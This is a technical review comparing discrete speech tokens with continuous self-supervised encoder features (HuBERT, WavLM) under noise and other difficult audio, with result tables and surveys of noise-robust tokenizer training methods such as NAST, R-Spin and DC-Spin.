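The original model answered 55% of the questions correctly when given silence, so at −10 dB the recording was adding only about 2 points. Training raised the score by 6.0 points with the recording and by 4.3 points with silence. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from better guessing based on the text, and perhaps 1.7 points from better use of the sound. Guessing from the text also affects the figures in *SEE*, which come from a similar multiple-choice test, and it may be why accuracy there fell so little in heavy noise.

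The benefit also shrinks as the noise gets weaker, from 6.0 points at −10 dB to 2.1 at −5 dB, 1.2 at 0 dB and 0.1 at 5 dB. At 10 dB, the trained model did 1.3 points worse than the original.

Luo and colleagues trained EchoDistill's student model on ten types of added noise, but what it learned did not carry over to echoing rooms or phone lines. They tested it on 15 other kinds of audio damage, covering reverberation, limited bandwidth, filtering, clipping and lossy compression. Accuracy fell by 0.5 points on average and was lower in 10 of the 15 conditions.

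## From the same encoder, do tokens or continuous features serve the language model better?

Continuous features usually serve the language model better, on both clean and noisy speech. Wang and colleagues found this in the broadest comparison so far, which fed tokens and continuous features from the same two encoders to the same two language models. It is less clear whether noise widens the gap. A tokenizer that resists noise would fix most of the problem if tokens do well in quiet conditions and fail in noise, but not if they are somewhat worse everywhere.

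### Six tasks, two encoders, two language models

Both routes started from the last layer of HuBERT-Large or WavLM-Large. The token route grouped the features into 2,000 clusters and encoded the cluster sequences with 6,000 byte-pair units, while the continuous route passed the features through a linear adapter. The language models were Qwen1.5-0.5B and Llama 3.1-8B, trained with the same learning rate, batch size and optimiser for both routes.

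The models transcribed speech, wrote down its individual sounds, translated it, spotted one-word commands, named the speaker's intention and recognised emotion. For transcription, Wang and colleagues used the two LibriSpeech test sets, GigaSpeech (a large collection with many accents and settings) and CHiME-4, in which people read newspaper sentences on a bus, in a café, in a pedestrian area and at a street junction. The intentions came from SLURP, a set of spoken requests recorded in various accents with close and distant microphones. These are the results with HuBERT:

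| Task | Qwen, tokens | Qwen, continuous | Llama, tokens | Llama, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, easier set (WER) | 4.56% | 4.91% | 2.56% | 1.76% |
| LibriSpeech, harder set (WER) | 9.79% | 6.43% | 6.49% | 4.58% |
| GigaSpeech (WER) | 19.40% | 17.45% | 12.86% | 9.04% |
| CHiME-4 (WER) | 13.35% | 8.62% | 10.56% | 5.72% |
| Speech sounds (error rate) | 9.69% | 12.84% | 7.85% | 9.83% |
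| English to German (BLEU, higher is better) | 20.1 | 25.4 | 25.1 | 34.4 |
| One-word commands (accuracy) | 93.7% | 95.4% | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| Intention, SLURP (accuracy) | 57.0% | 76.8% | 63.4% | 86.8% |
| Emotion (accuracy) | 38.7% | 56.7% | 39.8% | 64.5% |

(BLEU measures how far a translation overlaps with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100.)

Across both encoders and all test sets, continuous features won 38 of 44 comparisons. Tokens won all four comparisons on speech sounds, by 2 to 3.4 percentage points. They also won two others by small margins, with HuBERT and Qwen on the easier audiobooks and with WavLM and Llama on one of two sets of one-word commands.

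Wang and colleagues attribute the tokens' better result on speech sounds to the way tokens line up with those sounds. The models for that task were trained on only 100 hours of audiobooks, so the result may also reflect how quickly a model learns from tokens. The test used clean audiobooks, so it gives no evidence about noise.

On emotion, by contrast, continuous features gave 57% to 66% accuracy, while tokens stayed between 36% and 40% whichever language model read them. Much of the emotion in a voice is in its pitch and rhythm, and k-means seems to drop these first. *Lexical Tone is Hard to Quantize* (2026) examined Mandarin and Yorùbá, in which the pitch of a syllable can change which word it is. The encoder vectors preserved tone well, but turning them into tokens always damaged information about tone more than information about consonants and vowels.

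Wang and colleagues also conclude that the gap tends to grow with the size of the language model. That holds for translation and emotion, but on CHiME-4 the gap hardly changed, going from 4.7 to 4.8 points with HuBERT and from 4.3 to 3.7 with WavLM. On the harder audiobooks, it almost halved with both encoders. Some of the difference between the models may come from the training method, because Wang and colleagues adjusted all of Qwen's parameters but trained only small add-on matrices in Llama's attention layers, a method called LoRA.

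### Worse everywhere, or worse in noise?

Tokens gave 1.5 to 1.8 times as many errors as continuous features on CHiME-4, which looks like weakness in noise. But they also gave more errors on most of the other transcription tests. One way to separate a general handicap from a noise handicap is to ask how many times a system's errors multiply between an easy test and a hard one. If tokens are only worse in general, both routes should have about the same multiple. These multiples are calculated from Wang and colleagues' word error rates, with the easier LibriSpeech set as the starting point:

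| Encoder and language model | Harder LibriSpeech, tokens | Harder LibriSpeech, continuous | CHiME-4, tokens | CHiME-4, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, Qwen | 2.1 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| WavLM, Qwen | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| HuBERT, Llama | 2.5 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| WavLM, Llama | 2.5 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.3 |

With Llama, errors grew by the same factor for tokens and continuous features between the easier and harder audiobooks. With Qwen, they grew more for tokens, especially with HuBERT, where they rose 2.1-fold for tokens and 1.3-fold for continuous features. That gap is partly due to HuBERT's continuous features doing oddly badly on the easier set with Qwen. Their error rate there was 4.91%, against 2.92% for WavLM's, which makes their growth on the harder set look small.

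On CHiME-4, the answer depends on the encoder. With both language models, errors grew faster for tokens when the encoder was HuBERT and slightly faster for continuous features when it was WavLM. WavLM's training included noisy speech, which may reduce the errors the quantiser introduces, though the experiment can't confirm this.

These multiples are rough. The harder LibriSpeech set contains speakers who are difficult to transcribe, and noise is only one possible reason for the difficulty. The CHiME-4 sentences come from a newspaper rather than from novels, and the CHiME-4 models were trained on different data from the LibriSpeech models. A proper test would use the same sentences with and without noise.

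In *Frontend Token Enhancement for Token-Based Speech Recognition*, Ashihara, Horiguchi and colleagues (2026) compare tokens with continuous features from the same encoder, WavLM-Large. They made the tokens with 1,000 clusters and 2,000 byte-pair units. The decoder was an ordinary speech recogniser trained on CHiME-4, with no large language model. They also trained a recogniser on filterbank features, which record only the energy in 80 frequency bands and involve no pre-trained encoder. CHiME-4's simulated test set mixes clean recordings with noise, so they could score the clean originals as well.

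| Input | Clean originals | Simulated noise | Real noisy recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM, continuous | 1.5% | 11.0% | 6.8% |
| WavLM, tokens | 3.4% | 18.6% | 13.5% |
| Filterbank, continuous | 7.4% | 25.1% | 23.0% |

Tokens gave 2.3 times as many errors as continuous features on clean speech and 1.7 times as many in simulated noise, but the gap in WER grew from 1.9 to 7.6 points. The token system's WER in noise was 18.6%, roughly halfway between the 13% or so it would have had if the gap had stayed at 1.9 points and the 25% or so if the ratio had stayed at 2.3.

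The absolute and relative increases in errors are both legitimate measures. With noise, a user sees about 15 extra errors per hundred words with tokens and fewer than 10 with continuous features, so the disadvantage of tokens does grow. But the token system did not collapse, and its errors grew by a smaller factor, 5.5 against 7.3 for the continuous system.

Tokens performed this well even though noise greatly changed the tokenizer's output, with a unit edit distance of 65.7% between clean and noisy speech after merging repeats. The recogniser was trained on noisy CHiME-4 speech and evidently learned to transcribe many of the altered sequences.

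The comparison slightly favours continuous features, because they were a learned blend of all of WavLM's layers, while the tokens came from only the 21st layer. Even so, WavLM tokens beat continuous filterbank features on every set. Continuous features do not guarantee robustness, and the quality of the encoder can matter more than whether a quantiser is used.

### How much the encoder matters, and how much the lost certainty

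Onda, Fukayama and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Soft Distributions of SSL-Derived Discrete Speech Tokens for Downstream Inference*, show this more starkly. They trained speech recognisers on 100 hours of LibriSpeech and tested them on speech of kinds the recognisers had never met: lectures, real CHiME-4 recordings from one microphone, and English read by Japanese learners. Both routes used layer 21 of HuBERT-Large or WavLM-Large, so here the layer is the same too. They tried 128, 1,024 and 4,096 clusters. These are some of the WERs:

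| Encoder and input | LibriSpeech, easier set | Lectures | CHiME-4 | Learners' English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, continuous | 3.1% | 10.5% | 52.7% | 50.5% |
| HuBERT, 4,096 clusters | 4.0% | 11.9% | 56.3% | 51.0% |
| WavLM, continuous | 3.0% | 7.8% | 16.0% | 38.9% |
| WavLM, 128 clusters | 6.4% | 15.4% | 27.8% | 53.9% |
| WavLM, 4,096 clusters | 3.8% | 10.1% | 19.3% | 41.5% |

On the noisy speech of CHiME-4, replacing WavLM's continuous features with tokens from 4,096 clusters raised the error rate by 3.3 points, while replacing WavLM with HuBERT raised it by 36.7 points. The two encoders performed almost equally on clean audiobooks, so a test on clean speech would not have revealed HuBERT's weakness in noise. WavLM's tokens gave 27% more errors than its continuous features on clean audiobooks and 21% more on CHiME-4, so the relative increase from quantisation was no larger in noise.

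The tokens' disadvantage also shrinks steadily as the codebook grows, from 11.8 points on CHiME-4 with 128 clusters to 3.3 with 4,096. A larger codebook has more boundaries for noise to push a vector across, but each entry represents its vectors more accurately, and in this test the accuracy mattered more.

For HuBERT, these figures differ greatly from those of Wang and colleagues, whose model had a WER of only 10.8% on CHiME-4 using HuBERT's continuous features. That model was trained only on LibriSpeech, for a total of 960 hours of data, and used a language model as its decoder. The two groups may also have used recordings from different CHiME-4 microphones, and some of the six are easier than others. Tokens and continuous features can therefore be compared within each paper but not across the two.

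Onda and colleagues' main purpose was to recover what the quantiser discards about how certain each token assignment was. They kept ordinary tokens for training but changed what the recogniser receives in use. For each feature vector x they computed the squared distance D_k to every centroid k and turned the distances into probabilities:

p(k | x) = exp(−D_k / τ) ÷ Σ_j exp(−D_j / τ)

The recogniser, which needs no retraining, then receives the average of its learned vectors for all the tokens, weighted by these probabilities. The temperature τ controls how far the weight spreads. With centroids at 0 and 1 and τ = 0.1, a feature at 0.98 puts practically all its weight on the token for 1, while a feature at 0.53 puts 65% there and 35% on the token for 0.

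With 4,096 clusters, this lowered WER on CHiME-4 from 19.3% to 17.8% for WavLM and from 56.3% to 54.4% for HuBERT, closing about half of the gap to continuous features. On the easier audiobooks, the same change closed only about an eighth of the gap, lowering WavLM's WER from 3.8% to 3.7%. So information about how close each cluster assignment was helps little on clean speech, but losing it accounts for a large part of the tokens' disadvantage in noise.

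On learners' English, the weighted tokens matched or slightly beat the continuous features, with WERs of 38.8% against 38.9% for WavLM and 49.4% against 50.5% for HuBERT. Onda and colleagues suggest that this is because tokens leave out irrelevant detail of the voice. But the researchers used a different temperature for this test set than for the others, and a temperature chosen to suit the test would account for a difference of this size.

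### Does more training data close the gap?

A language model that struggles with noisy tokens might only need more practice. Wang and colleagues tested this with HuBERT and Qwen, training on LibriSpeech alone, on CHiME-4 alone, and on both, and then measuring the WER on CHiME-4:

| Training data | Tokens | Continuous features |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, 960 hours | 20.35% | 10.81% |
| CHiME-4 | 16.76% | 8.62% |
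| CHiME-4 and LibriSpeech | 11.37% | 6.59% |

Between the first row and the last, errors fell by 44% with tokens and by 39% with continuous features. The token system improved by more points, 9.0 against 4.2, largely because it had more errors to remove. They describe the gains for continuous features as minimal and infer that such features are less sensitive to training conditions, but their results don't support this.

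The middle row has another problem. The WER for tokens after training on CHiME-4 is 16.76% here but 13.35% in the main results, although the encoder, language model and test set appear to be the same. The continuous figure is 8.62% in both places. If 16.76% is right, adding LibriSpeech cut errors by 32% for tokens and 24% for continuous features. If 13.35% is right, the cut for tokens was only 15%, so continuous features gained more from the extra data.

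The continuous system did better either way. Even the token system trained on both collections, at 11.37%, did worse than the continuous system that had never trained on CHiME-4, at 10.81%. The only advantage tokens could have over continuous features from the same encoder was being easier to learn from, and with this much training on noisy speech, tokens did not outperform them.

The SLURP results follow the same pattern. Qwen identified intents from tokens with 57.0% accuracy. Training it first to transcribe the SLURP recordings raised this to 66.4%, and training it on 100 hours of LibriSpeech raised it to 67.2%. With continuous features, the figures were 76.8%, 81.2% and 80.9%. The LibriSpeech training therefore removed 24% of the wrong answers with tokens and 17% with continuous features. *A Comparative Study of Discrete Speech Tokens for Semantic-Related Tasks*, an earlier paper from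 the same group, reports a similar gain for WavLM's tokens, from 60.0% to 72.0%.

Transcription practice helped so much that part of the original failure was probably in recognizing the words, rather than in understanding what the speaker wanted. But the SLURP results don't show that noise was the reason, because the recordings combine background sound, distance from the microphone and accents such as Indian English, and Wang and colleagues report a single accuracy for all of them. The 20-point gap alone isn't evidence of noise either, since the gap on emotion was about as wide.

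### One tokenizer, before and after its quantiser

The comparisons so far set a tokenizer with merging and byte-pair encoding against an adapter with joined frames, so the two differ in several steps. Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, came closer to isolating the effect of the quantiser. They used StableToken, a tokenizer which combines several quantisers by voting, and fed its representation from either just before or just after quantisation to SmolLM2, a small language model with 135 million parameters. They trained the language model to recognise the intentions of spoken commands from clean recordings only, then tested it on clean recordings and on recordings with Gaussian noise.

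| Representation | Clean | Gaussian noise | Loss from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before quantisation | 96.7 | 95.4 | 1.3 |
| After quantisation | 91.0 | 89.5 | 1.5 |
| Cost of quantising | 5.7 | 5.9 | |

Quantising reduced performance by nearly the same amount in noise as on clean speech, making this the clearest case of tokens doing worse in general, with noise adding almost nothing to the gap. The language model was trained without noisy speech, so if it helps that even a wrong token comes from a familiar vocabulary, tokens should have had their best chance here, but they still did worse than continuous features.

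StableToken is a favourable example, however, because Song and colleagues designed it so that noise changes few of its tokens. Plain k-means would probably have lost more. The noise was probably also mild, since Gaussian noise lay about 15 dB below the speech in the transcription tests of Zhang, Mi and colleagues. Spoken commands also come from a narrow set, so a model can often guess the intention from a word or two.

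In the same test, the language model received only the representation before quantisation from several other tokenizers, which shows how much damage noise does without a quantiser. In Gaussian noise, the score fell from 25.1 to 9.1 with DAC's features, from 54.1 to 27.6 with MOSS-Audio-Tokenizer's, and only from 92.3 to 87.8 with those of the more speech-oriented XY-Tokenizer. These losses are many times larger than the 0.2 points that StableToken's quantiser added to the effect of noise. Zhang, Mi and colleagues therefore argue that a model may still recover the meaning when many tokens change, as long as the encoder's representation stays close to the clean one.

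None of these experiments runs both routes through a series of SNRs, which would show whether there is a noise level at which tokens start to fail faster. The nearest equivalent uses a different kind of difficulty. Dysarthria is a speech disorder in which the speaker has poor control of the muscles, and recordings of it come graded by how well listeners understand the speaker. In *Differentiable and Severity-invariant Discrete Tokens for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the same recogniser received either continuous HuBERT features or k-means tokens with 100 clusters:

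| Intelligibility of the speaker | Continuous | Tokens | Extra errors with tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3.15% | 3.43% | 9% |
| Medium | 14.01% | 15.37% | 10% |
| Low | 24.86% | 26.39% | 6% |
| Very low | 59.73% | 63.01% | 5% |

The disadvantage of tokens grew from 0.3 to 3.3 points as the speech became harder to understand, but the proportional disadvantage stayed small and if anything declined. The results could differ for noisy speech, since noise adds sound that isn't speech, but the pattern matches the one in the CHiME-4 experiments with WavLM.

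### Settings that tilt the comparison

K-means is about the simplest quantiser there is. The earlier paper by Wang's group tried several settings for it with Qwen on LibriSpeech. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 clusters cut the WER of HuBERT's tokens from 7.48% to 5.02% on the easier set, and going to 3,000 changed almost nothing. The size of the byte-pair vocabulary had a more awkward effect:

| Byte-pair units (2,000 clusters) | HuBERT, easier set | HuBERT, harder set | WavLM, easier set | WavLM, harder set |
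|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.02% | 10.55% | 5.04% | 10.11% |
| 4,000 | 4.99% | 10.78% | 4.88% | 10.62% |
| 6,000 | 4.56% | 9.79% | 4.72% | 10.45% |
| 8,000 | 5.04% | 11.20% | 4.62% | 10.82% |

Byte-pair encoding lowered the error on the easier set in five of six cases and raised it on the harder set in five of six. Most of the differences are below one point, so each could be chance. Together they fit the concern that one changed token can break up a longer unit, which does more harm when tokens change often. Wang, Xie and colleagues also found that merging repeated tokens and applying byte-pair encoding raised the WER on dysarthric speech, from 24.3% to 25.0% on one collection and from 9.7% to 11.8% on another, although their vocabulary had only 200 units.

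The setting that does best on clean speech may therefore do worse than others on difficult speech. The usual setting of 6,000 units was chosen with the easier LibriSpeech set in mind. None of these papers repeats the sweep on noisy recordings, which would be a more useful test for a voice assistant in a car.

Wang and colleagues also fix the encoder layer, using the last of 24 for all their main results. In transcription tests on LibriSpeech, *A Comparative Study of Discrete Speech Tokens for Semantic-Related Tasks* found the lowest error at layer 17 of WavLM and layer 22 of HuBERT. For emotion, HuBERT's continuous features worked best from around layers 4 to 6. The last layer is a poor choice for some tasks, and it may not hurt tokens and continuous features equally.

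*Beyond Encoder Fusion* (Gangbadja, Rouvier and Lefevre, 2026) reused the token recipe, keeping the last layer, the 2,000 clusters and the 6,000 units, but switched to the newer Qwen2.5-0.5B. With HuBERT tokens, the newer language model and its training lowered the WER on the easier audiobooks from the 4.56% of Wang and colleagues to 3.71%, but on the harder set only from 9.79% to 9.70%.

Gangbadja and colleagues then trained a single language model on tokens from HuBERT, WavLM and a multilingual encoder, so that it learned three token versions of every sentence. Given only WavLM's tokens at test time, it had error rates of 3.30% on the easier test set and 8.13% on the harder one. They ran no system with continuous features, but Wang and colleagues' older Qwen model, which used WavLM's continuous features, had error rates of 2.92% and 4.61%. The tokens did nearly as well as the continuous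 features on the easier set but gave 1.8 times as many errors on the harder one.

### When the encoder learns too

In all the comparisons above, the encoder stayed fixed, and only the quantiser or the adapter and the model behind it adapted to the task. Two groups also let the training reach the encoder. Ashihara and colleagues retrained WavLM on noisy speech so that it puts out the tokens of the clean recording. Wang, Xie and colleagues trained HuBERT, the quantiser and the recogniser together on dysarthric speech. Both then compared their tokens with continuous features from the fixed encoder, and with continuous features from an encoder that had also had further training on the task:

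| WER | Tokens, encoder trained further | Continuous, encoder fixed | Continuous, encoder trained further |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHiME-4, simulated noise | 6.1% | 8.0% | 5.6% |
| CHiME-4, real recordings | 4.0% | 4.4% | 3.5% |
| Dysarthric speech, first collection | 22.1% | 22.9% | 21.0% |
| Dysarthric speech, second collection | 7.9% | 8.9% | 7.4% |

(The CHiME-4 systems in this table had help from a separate language model that rescored their transcripts, so their error rates are lower than those given earlier.)

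The order is the same in all four rows. Tokens from an encoder with extra training beat continuous features from one without it, so a paper can truthfully report that tokens outperform continuous features. When both come from an encoder with that training, continuous features lead by 0.5 to 1.1 points, as expected from the data-processing inequality. This margin is far smaller than the 7.6-point gap between the two in CHiME-4's simulated noise when WavLM stayed fixed.

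## How can a tokenizer be trained to ignore noise?

Most methods for making a tokenizer resist noise rely on the idea Ashihara and colleagues used to retrain WavLM. The researcher adds noise or echo to a copy of a clean recording, passes both versions through the tokenizer, and penalises any difference between the outputs. A program makes the altered copies, so this part of the training needs no transcripts.

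A tokenizer trained with the penalty alone can satisfy it perfectly by giving every frame the same token. Its output never changes, so its unit edit distance (UED) is zero, but the tokens carry no information about the words. *Augmentation Invariant Discrete Representation for Generative Spoken Language Modeling* (Gat, Kreuk and colleagues, 2022) introduced UED and warned about this collapse. Training therefore needs a second signal that keeps the tokens informative about the words, and much of the difference between methods is in the choice of that signal.

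### Why the penalty comes before quantisation

Training adjusts a network's weights in the direction that lowers a penalty, so a tiny change in the weights has to produce a tiny change in the penalty. Tokens do not change gradually. Suppose the centroids are at 0 and 1, the clean feature is 0.40 and the noisy one is 0.60, so the two frames get different tokens. Moving the noisy feature to 0.59 brings it closer to the clean one, but it still gets the token for 1, so a penalty that counts mismatched tokens does not change.

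A common workaround is to compute the gradient as if the quantiser had passed the vector through unchanged. The size of the correction then depends on the distance between the two codebook entries, not between the features. For example, if the clean feature rounds to 0, a noisy feature at 0.49 gets no correction, while one at 0.51 gets a full-sized one. This is probably why Song and colleagues warn that a consistency penalty on discrete codes gives unstable gradients. In StableToken, they compare the vectors just before rounding.

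Another solution is to turn the distances to the centroids into probabilities, with the same formula that Onda and colleagues used for their weighted tokens. If the clean recording's token is k, the penalty for the noisy frame x is

penalty = −log p(k | x)

With a temperature of 0.1, the noisy feature at 0.60 gives the correct token a probability of 12% and a penalty of 2.13. Moving the feature to 0.59 raises the probability to 14% and lowers the penalty to 1.95, which gives training a gradient to follow. The penalty is also unaffected by movement that can't change the token. A shift parallel to the boundary between two centroids doesn't change their relative probabilities, whereas a penalty on the squared distance between the clean and noisy vectors includes the full shift.

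### Clean tokens as labels for noisy speech

Gat and colleagues kept HuBERT fixed and replaced only the quantiser. They used k-means to tokenize HuBERT's features of the clean recording, and passed an altered copy of the recording through the same HuBERT and into a new three-layer network. This network outputs a probability for every token at each frame and is trained to predict the clean recording's tokens.

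Their alterations were changes of speed by up to 20%, pitch shifts of up to four semitones, simulated room echo, and noise at 5 to 15 dB. A slowed recording has more frames than the original, so frames can't be matched one to one. The researchers therefore merged repeated tokens in the clean sequence and used connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a loss from speech recognition. CTC adds up the probability of every frame-by-frame sequence that merges into the target. For the target 12 40 7 and five frames, six sequences qualify, among them 12 12 40 7 7 and 12 40 40 40 7. (CTC's optional blank symbol allows more.)

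Once the new quantiser converged, it replaced k-means as the source of labels for training another quantiser. The whole process used 100 hours of audiobooks and a few hours on one graphics processor.

With 100 tokens in the vocabulary, UED in noise fell from 31.4% for k-means to 28.1% after one round and 25.1% after repeated rounds. Gat and colleagues describe the relative reduction from one round as at least 30%, but in their results it ranges from 9% to 31% and is smallest for noise. The tokenizer had not collapsed, since its tokens also became better at separating similar speech sounds. With 500 tokens, errors in separating these sounds across different speakers fell from 11.4% to 9.6% on the harder recordings. Training HuBERT as well lowered UED further but made the tokens worse at separating sounds.

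K-means still supplied the original labels, so its mistakes carried over. Messica and Adi (2024), in *NAST*, removed it. Their tokenizer has three parts:

- A predictor scores every token for each frame of HuBERT features and picks one.
- A residual encoder averages over the whole recording and produces a single vector, meant for lasting properties such as the speaker's voice.
- A decoder rebuilds the HuBERT features from the tokens and that one vector.

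Training minimises

L = L_reconstruction + λ₁ L_diversity + λ₂ L_robustness

The reconstruction term makes the tokens carry the information the decoder needs, and the diversity term rewards using many different tokens. The robustness term is the cross-entropy penalty above, computed after stretching or squeezing the altered recording's scores to the clean recording's length. But raising λ₂ tended to reduce the number of tokens in use, so Messica and Adi had to raise both weights together, in small steps.

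They trained on 960 hours of audiobooks with the same kinds of alteration as Gat and colleagues. These are the UEDs with 100 tokens:

| Tokenizer | Noise | Change of speed | Reverberation | Pitch shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 31.4% | 42.0% | 30.4% | 48.7% |
| Gat and colleagues | 25.1% | 29.7% | 21.3% | 32.8% |
| NAST | 10.8% | 17.5% | 10.4% | 18.7% |

The benefit to a language model was smaller. Messica and Adi trained language models on clean speech only, using either NAST or k-means tokens, and tested them on clean and altered recordings. On the test of choosing a real word over an invented one, NAST with 100 tokens scored 73.4% on clean speech and 70.0% on altered speech, against 67.8% and 64.5% for k-means. NAST's lead was about the same on both kinds of speech, because the alterations lowered both models' scores by about 3.3 points.

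With 200 tokens, NAST was more robust than k-means on the test of choosing the sensible ending to a story. Its score fell from 66.7% on clean recordings to 64.5% on altered ones, while the k-means score fell from 67.6% to 58.0%. With only 50 tokens, k-means scored higher in both conditions.

### Why NAST's advantage shrank in another test

NAST's advantage was much smaller in Song and colleagues' comparison of released tokenizers. Its average UED was 17.1%, compared with 20.2% for HuBERT with k-means, and the two were level in recorded everyday noise, the kind closest to what NAST was trained on.

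The vocabulary sizes don't explain this, because they favoured NAST, which had 200 tokens while the k-means tokenizer had 500. A larger vocabulary raises UED. In Gat and colleagues' k-means measurements, going from 500 to 200 tokens lowers UED in noise by about a tenth, so with equal vocabularies NAST's lead in Song and colleagues' test might have been only one or two points.

Milder noise explains why K-means did better in Song and colleagues' test than in Messica and Adi's, but not why NAST did worse. Song and colleagues added everyday sounds at 16 dB, while Messica and Adi used 5 to 15 dB. K-means had a UED of 18.5% in the milder noise and about 35% in the stronger noise. With 200 tokens, NAST had a UED of 18.7% in the milder noise and 11.9% in the stronger noise, so something other than the noise must have changed.

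One possible explanation is that the speech differed. NAST was trained on audiobooks, while Song and colleagues tested on FLEURS, which has different speakers and recording conditions. NAST may have learned to give stable tokens mainly for speech that resembles audiobooks.

The released version of NAST may also differ from the one in the paper. *DC-Spin* trained its own language models on tokens from the released version. With 200 tokens, they scored 70.5% on the real-word test, compared with the 76.4% Messica and Adi had reported.

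The scoring method could also affect the results. The formula in Gat and colleagues' paper divides the number of edits between merged sequences by the number of frames. Merging shortens k-means sequences for audiobooks from 50 tokens a second to about 36, so dividing by the merged length instead would raise the score by more than a third.

The k-means and Gat rows in the NAST paper match the earlier paper's figures to two decimal places. Messica and Adi evidently copied them, so those tokenizers and NAST may not have been tested on the same altered recordings. NAST's fourteen-point lead over Gat and colleagues therefore comes from a less controlled comparison than Song and colleagues' test, which ran every tokenizer on the same files.

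### Training the encoder as well

Both of these methods keep HuBERT frozen, so noise has already shifted its vectors before they reach the new quantiser. *R-Spin* (Chang and Glass, 2023) retrains the encoder too. It builds on Spin, an earlier method from the same group that trains an encoder to ignore who is speaking.

Spin makes a copy of each recording with the pitch and the resonances of the voice altered, so that it sounds like a different person. The encoder and a learnable codebook turn each frame of either version into a set of probabilities p over the codebook entries. A smoothing step then adjusts these into targets q that spread the frames of a batch over the whole codebook, which rules out the one-token solution. Each version has to predict the other's target:

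L_Spin = −½ Σₖ [ q(k | altered) log p(k | original) + q(k | original) log p(k | altered) ]

Spin works only when training is limited to the top layers of the encoder. If all layers are trained, the output becomes unrelated to the input, despite the smoothing. But much of the separation of speech from noise happens in the lower layers, so a method for handling noise has to train them too.

Chang and Glass solved this by adding another training target. They took tokens from a trained Spin model, merged repeats, and applied byte-pair encoding to get 40,000 longer units that correspond fairly well to speech sounds and letters. The encoder has to predict the unit at each frame, and because these labels never change, they keep the encoder stable. Chang and Glass then added noise to both versions of each recording, at −10 to 10 dB, using music, other voices and outdoor sounds.

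The encoder was tested by freezing it and training a small recogniser on its continuous features. In background noise at 0 dB, the error rate for speech sounds fell from 45.1% with WavLM to 16.7% with the retrained version. It also fell in conditions absent from the training, from 59.9% to 33.7% in Gaussian noise and from 19.4% to 14.9% in reverberation. On clean speech, R-Spin and plain Spin both had an error rate of 8.2%, so the noise training did not increase errors there.

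Removing parts of the method showed which ones mattered. These are word error rates (WERs) on real CHiME-4 recordings:

| Version, starting from WavLM | WER |
|---|---|
| No further training | 52.4% |
| Full R-Spin | 26.4% |
| Without altered voices | 28.3% |
| Without the Spin loss | 31.9% |
| Without the fixed labels | 47.8% |
| Without added noise | 49.4% |

Most of the improvement came from the training noise and the fixed labels. Some of that noise came from CHiME-4's own background recordings, so CHiME-4 did not test R-Spin in an unfamiliar environment. R-Spin processed only 8,200 hours of speech in total, compared with 105,000 for Robust data2vec, which reached 17.5% on the same test.

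All of these results use continuous features, so they provide little evidence about tokens. In Song and colleagues' comparison, R-Spin's tokens changed slightly less than NAST's, although its vocabulary was ten times as large.

*DC-Spin* went back to altering only the voice, with no added noise, and gave the encoder two codebooks. The larger one, with 4,096 entries, pushes the encoder to make fine distinctions between sounds, and the smaller one, with 500, supplies the tokens. For the strongest version, the researchers pre-trained a new HuBERT on 124,000 hours of speech, using Spin's tokens as labels, and then taught it to write down speech sounds from about 3,000 hours of transcribed speech. These are the UEDs with 500 tokens:

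| Tokenizer | Noise | Reverberation | Change of speed | Pitch shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 36.5% | 39.7% | 50.6% | 58.9% |
| Gat and colleagues | 27.5% | 25.8% | 36.5% | 40.8% |
| Spin | 22.3% | 13.8% | 30.5% | 35.9% |
| DC-Spin | 22.0% | 13.5% | 29.2% | 35.1% |
| DC-Spin, strongest version | 13.5% | 11.5% | 21.6% | 24.1% |

(The main table in *DC-Spin* misplaces the figures for Gat and colleagues in the same way as those for k-means, so both are corrected here.)

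This training included no noise or echo, yet both changed fewer of Spin's tokens than they did for a tokenizer that Gat and colleagues had trained on noise and echo. A plausible reason is that learning to ignore the speaker's voice moves the vectors for one speech sound closer together and away from those for other sounds, so a disturbance must be larger to push a vector across a boundary. The second codebook barely improved stability, while the better encoder, which was also trained on transcripts, improved it considerably.

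### A small network that writes the clean tokens

Retraining an encoder changes its vectors, so the old codebook may no longer fit, and a language model that learned the old tokens may not either. *Efficient Extraction of Noise-Robust Discrete Units from Self-Supervised Speech Models* (Poncelet, Wang and Van hamme, 2024) keeps both the encoder and the codebook and puts a small translator between them.

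They argued that the quantiser in Gat and colleagues' method could not judge how noisy a recording was, because it received only the encoder layer that k-means had used. Their denoiser combines all the encoder's layers with learned weights, including the lower ones, which retain more information about the acoustic conditions. An additional two-layer encoder processes this mixture. A three-layer decoder then generates the merged token sequence of the clean recording one token at a time, so it can insert and delete tokens as well as replace them.

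Poncelet and colleagues trained the denoiser on 30 hours of audiobooks, using five versions of each recording: one clean, one with echo, and three with noise at 0 to 20 dB. The denoiser has 8 million parameters, while the HuBERT model it works with has 95 million. The table shows the share of tokens that differ from those the original HuBERT produces for the clean recording.

| Tokenizer | Clean | Noise, 15–20 dB | Noise, 5–10 dB | Reverberation |
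|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT with k-means | 0% | 23.8% | 38.4% | 37.4% |
| HuBERT retrained to predict clean tokens | 15.4% | 24.0% | 31.4% | 34.3% |
| Denoiser | 13.3% | 21.1% | 27.3% | 25.9% |
| Denoiser with small trained blocks inside HuBERT | 15.0% | 21.1% | 26.0% | 25.5% |

The denoiser helped most in strong noise and echo. It changed more than one in eight tokens on clean speech, which limits its benefit at 15 to 20 dB, where the error fell by less than three points.

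Those changes on clean speech were mostly harmless. Poncelet and colleagues trained a recogniser on the original tokens of clean speech and never updated it. For the base-size encoders, giving it the denoiser's tokens lowered its WER in almost every condition, including clean speech, and in some cases more than halved it. The denoiser presumably replaces unusual tokens with ones more typical of the sound, which raises the edit distance but makes the sequence easier for the recogniser to transcribe.

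They also tried byte-pair encoding on the recogniser's input, but it didn't help, especially in noise. This fits the earlier evidence that changing a single token affects longer units more.

### Many speakers, one token sequence

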